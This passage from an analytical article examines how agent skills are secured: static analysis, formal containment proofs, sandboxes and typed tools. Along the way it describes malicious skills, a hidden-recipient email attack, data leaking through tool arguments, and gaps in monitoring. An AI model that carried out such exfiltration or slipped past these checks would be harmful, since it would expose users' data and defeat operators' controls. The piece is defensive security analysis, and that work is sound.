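The proof also needs *actual*(*r*), the highest level of access the skill uses in any run. If the analysis never underestimates, then *actual*(*r*) ≤ *inferred*(*r*). Combined with the condition above, this gives *actual*(*r*) ≤ *declared*(*r*), so the skill can't exceed the access its manifest declares.

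The theorem assumes that the analysis never underestimates a skill's access, which may not hold. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, extracts commands, web addresses, environment variables and blocks of code, then assigns each an access level. For example, a web address implies at least read access to the network. The tool may miss a command that a script assembles from fragments while it runs, or an address that the script reads from a file. Bhardwaj states that the theorem doesn't apply to operations the tool fails to extract.

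SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills in a generated benchmark and flagged none of 270 benign ones. These results are little evidence for the containment theorem, because pattern matching alone caught all 250 and a further analysis of how data moves through a skill caught no more. The benign skills were also easy to classify, because the generator gave them no malicious patterns, while real skills often start programs and use the network for good reasons. SkillFortify missed all eight skills that imitated the name of a private package, because analyzing a skill's own files cannot reveal that another package has the same name.

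### When a model interprets the instructions

The containment condition covers the files in a skill's folder, but the agent's behavior also depends on how the model interprets them. For example, `overdue-invoices` passes the analysis because its script contains no network access. If the model ignores the instruction "Do not send them" and calls the host's mail tool, the customers still receive the reminders. Bhardwaj excludes the model's interpretation from the guarantee. The paper also describes a sandbox that would check every action against the manifest during a session, but leaves building it to future work.

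Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, tries to cover the whole session. Metere, who also wrote *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, separates a skill's scripts, which a program can analyze, from the model, which the proof treats as an attacker that may request anything. Let *D* be the set of declared capabilities and *τ* the record of everything the model requests and the scripts do. The condition is that every capability appearing in *τ* belongs to *D*. Three methods together are meant to establish this:

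| Method | What it is meant to prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the scripts | No script uses an undeclared capability | Calls that the model makes itself |
| A typed function that all tool calls must pass through | No undeclared call from the model reaches a tool | What a script does once an allowed call has started it |
| A search through possible sessions | Every change has a matching log entry, up to a fixed number of calls | Longer sessions, which the host must check as they run |

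In the mail tool example, the typed function would reject the call if mail were not in *D*. Even if the model completely misunderstood the skill, it couldn't send anything by that route. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it is a weaker guarantee than the paper's main theorem.

The mismatch comes from Metere's definition of *τ*, which includes rejected requests. A model that requests an undeclared capability therefore breaks the condition even if the host refuses, and none of the three methods prevents such a request. The proof shows only that no undeclared capability gets used. That is the property a user needs, and the theorem would be correct if *τ* contained only completed actions.

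The released software is also weaker than the methods in the proof. Its script analysis searches for text patterns, so it has the same blind spots as SkillFortify. Its session search tries every possible sequence of calls. With |*D*| declared capabilities and *K* calls, there are (|*D*| + 1)^*K* sequences. Ten capabilities and eight calls give about 214 million, which a computer can handle. But Metere expects the search to cover about 100 calls, and even three capabilities would then give more than 10^60 sequences. The paper's worked example uses a logic solver, which can avoid trying the sequences one by one, but the default software doesn't include the solver.

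The paper also claims that an attacker who controls the model can leak at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits per call, or about 3.5 bits with ten capabilities. This bound counts only the model's choice of capability, not the arguments the tool receives. The body of one email could contain the entire ledger.

These methods may be most useful for finding honest mistakes. In Metere's worked example, the manifest of a skill for summarizing web pages listed reading from the network and a cache folder. The script analysis showed that the skill also writes to the cache, so its operator had to correct either the manifest or the script. Metere reports 53 automated tests and examples like this one, but no trial on a collection of real or malicious skills.

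### Containers, WebAssembly and Agent libOS

A sandbox restricts a script while it runs, so no one has to predict what the script will do. Sandboxes differ in what they isolate.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, processes and network, but the container normally shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. `overdue.py` could run in one unchanged, with the ledger's folder attached and the network switched off. If an attacker finds a flaw in the kernel, the script may escape the container. Products such as gVisor reduce that risk by placing another layer between the program and the kernel.

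A WebAssembly component is code compiled to a portable format, with its own memory and a typed list of the functions it needs from outside. It starts with no access to files or the network and can call only the functions its host supplies. This is close to a capability, since the host could give the invoice component access to one folder and nothing else. The drawback is that an ordinary Python script needs an interpreter and packages that work in WebAssembly.

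*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) isolates the agent's actions instead of the machine code. Loading a skill can add instructions and make more tools visible to the model, but it grants no permission to use existing files, accounts or services. For each action, the host checks that the agent holds a suitable capability, that the current task allows the action, that any required approval exists, and that enough of the budget remains. If the capability is missing, the action isn't allowed even with the user's approval.

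| | What it isolates | How code gets access | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A running program | The operator attaches folders and networks | The shared kernel and everything attached |
| WebAssembly component | One piece of compiled code | The host supplies functions and folders | Flaws in the WebAssembly runtime and misuse of the supplied functions |
| Agent libOS | Each action an agent requests | The host grants capabilities for specific resources | Programs outside its control, such as local MCP servers |

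Agent libOS also tracks the sensitivity of data. If an agent reads a confidential file, the host labels later data that may depend on it, and only destinations with clearance can receive that data. An agent with permission to use a Git repository therefore still can't push a secret to a remote server that lacks clearance. TACIT enforces a similar separation through types rather than labels.

In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS allowed no unauthorized effects and refused no legitimate actions (0 of 119 for each). These tasks tested whether the host enforced its rules, without a real model choosing the actions. With a real model, all 12 workflow runs were safe and completed the task, though 12 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. Another 30 runs compared revealing tools through skills with showing the model every tool from the start. Each approach was fully correct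 in 13 of 15 runs, so this small test showed no loss of correctness from hiding tools until a skill needs them.

Zhang doesn't claim that Agent libOS is a kernel-level sandbox. A local MCP server still runs as ordinary code under the user's account, so a company might reasonably put the whole system in a container as well.

None of these sandboxes fully stops the email skill with a hidden recipient, because the skill has no script to confine and misuses a mail tool that the user's task requires. If the host gives a WebAssembly component the function `sendEmail(to, subject, body)`, the type allows any address. Metere notes that sandboxes of this kind can block a system call but can't check whether it matches what the operator approved.

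Agent libOS could do better, because its rules require an operation to name every actual recipient. If the mail tool followed them, the host would check the stranger's address too. It could block a confidential message, but an everyday email would still go out, because by default an unknown destination may receive data of normal sensitivity. Stopping that email requires a rule restricting recipients, for example to addresses the user typed. The NOMOS experiment showed how much such a rule can interfere with legitimate tasks that require the agent to find an address in a message.

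### Abilities in tools, workflows in skills

Nick DiRienzo proposes keeping abilities in typed tools and using skills only to describe workflows. A refund skill would explain when to issue a refund and when to ask a manager, while `refund_order` would enforce the 50-euro limit. OpenAI gives similar advice about dividing work between skills and MCP servers.

This removes the hardest part of the containment proof. With no scripts whose behavior must be predicted, the host only has to check the model's tool calls. If the agent had no command line, this would also have blocked most of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, since those downloaded and ran outside code. The hidden-recipient attack would remain a danger because it consists entirely of a workflow. A typed tool could prevent it by saving drafts for the user to send.

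The best objection is that much of the value of skills comes from work nobody planned for. An analyst who receives a spreadsheet in an odd format may need a single-use script, and waiting for a developer to add a typed tool would lose that value. Pandey and colleagues found signs of shell commands in half of the skills they examined, so a strict rule would break a large share of the skills in marketplaces. Developers might then add a general `run_command` tool to get the skills working again, which would undo the protection.

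The objection is much stronger for data processing than for actions with outside effects. Spreadsheet conversion can take many forms, but a conversion script needs only an input file, an output file and no network, so a container or WebAssembly component suits it well. Payments, messages and deletions come in fewer forms and can do lasting damage, so they are worth the effort of building typed tools, even in a host that lets skills run scripts for everything else.

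### What hosts enforce by default

Hosts have mostly left these limits to the user. Bhardwaj found in February 2026 that OpenClaw's marketplace did not require skills to be signed or to declare their capabilities, and that nothing in Anthropic's skill system restricted a running skill to a declared set of capabilities. MCP servers declared the types of their tools' arguments but not the capabilities the tools used.

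According to their documentation, Claude Code still sets limits through permission rules and auto mode, and OpenClaw relies on users to read third-party skills before using them. Of the three hosts Dai compared, only DSH refuses to run commands without a sandbox.
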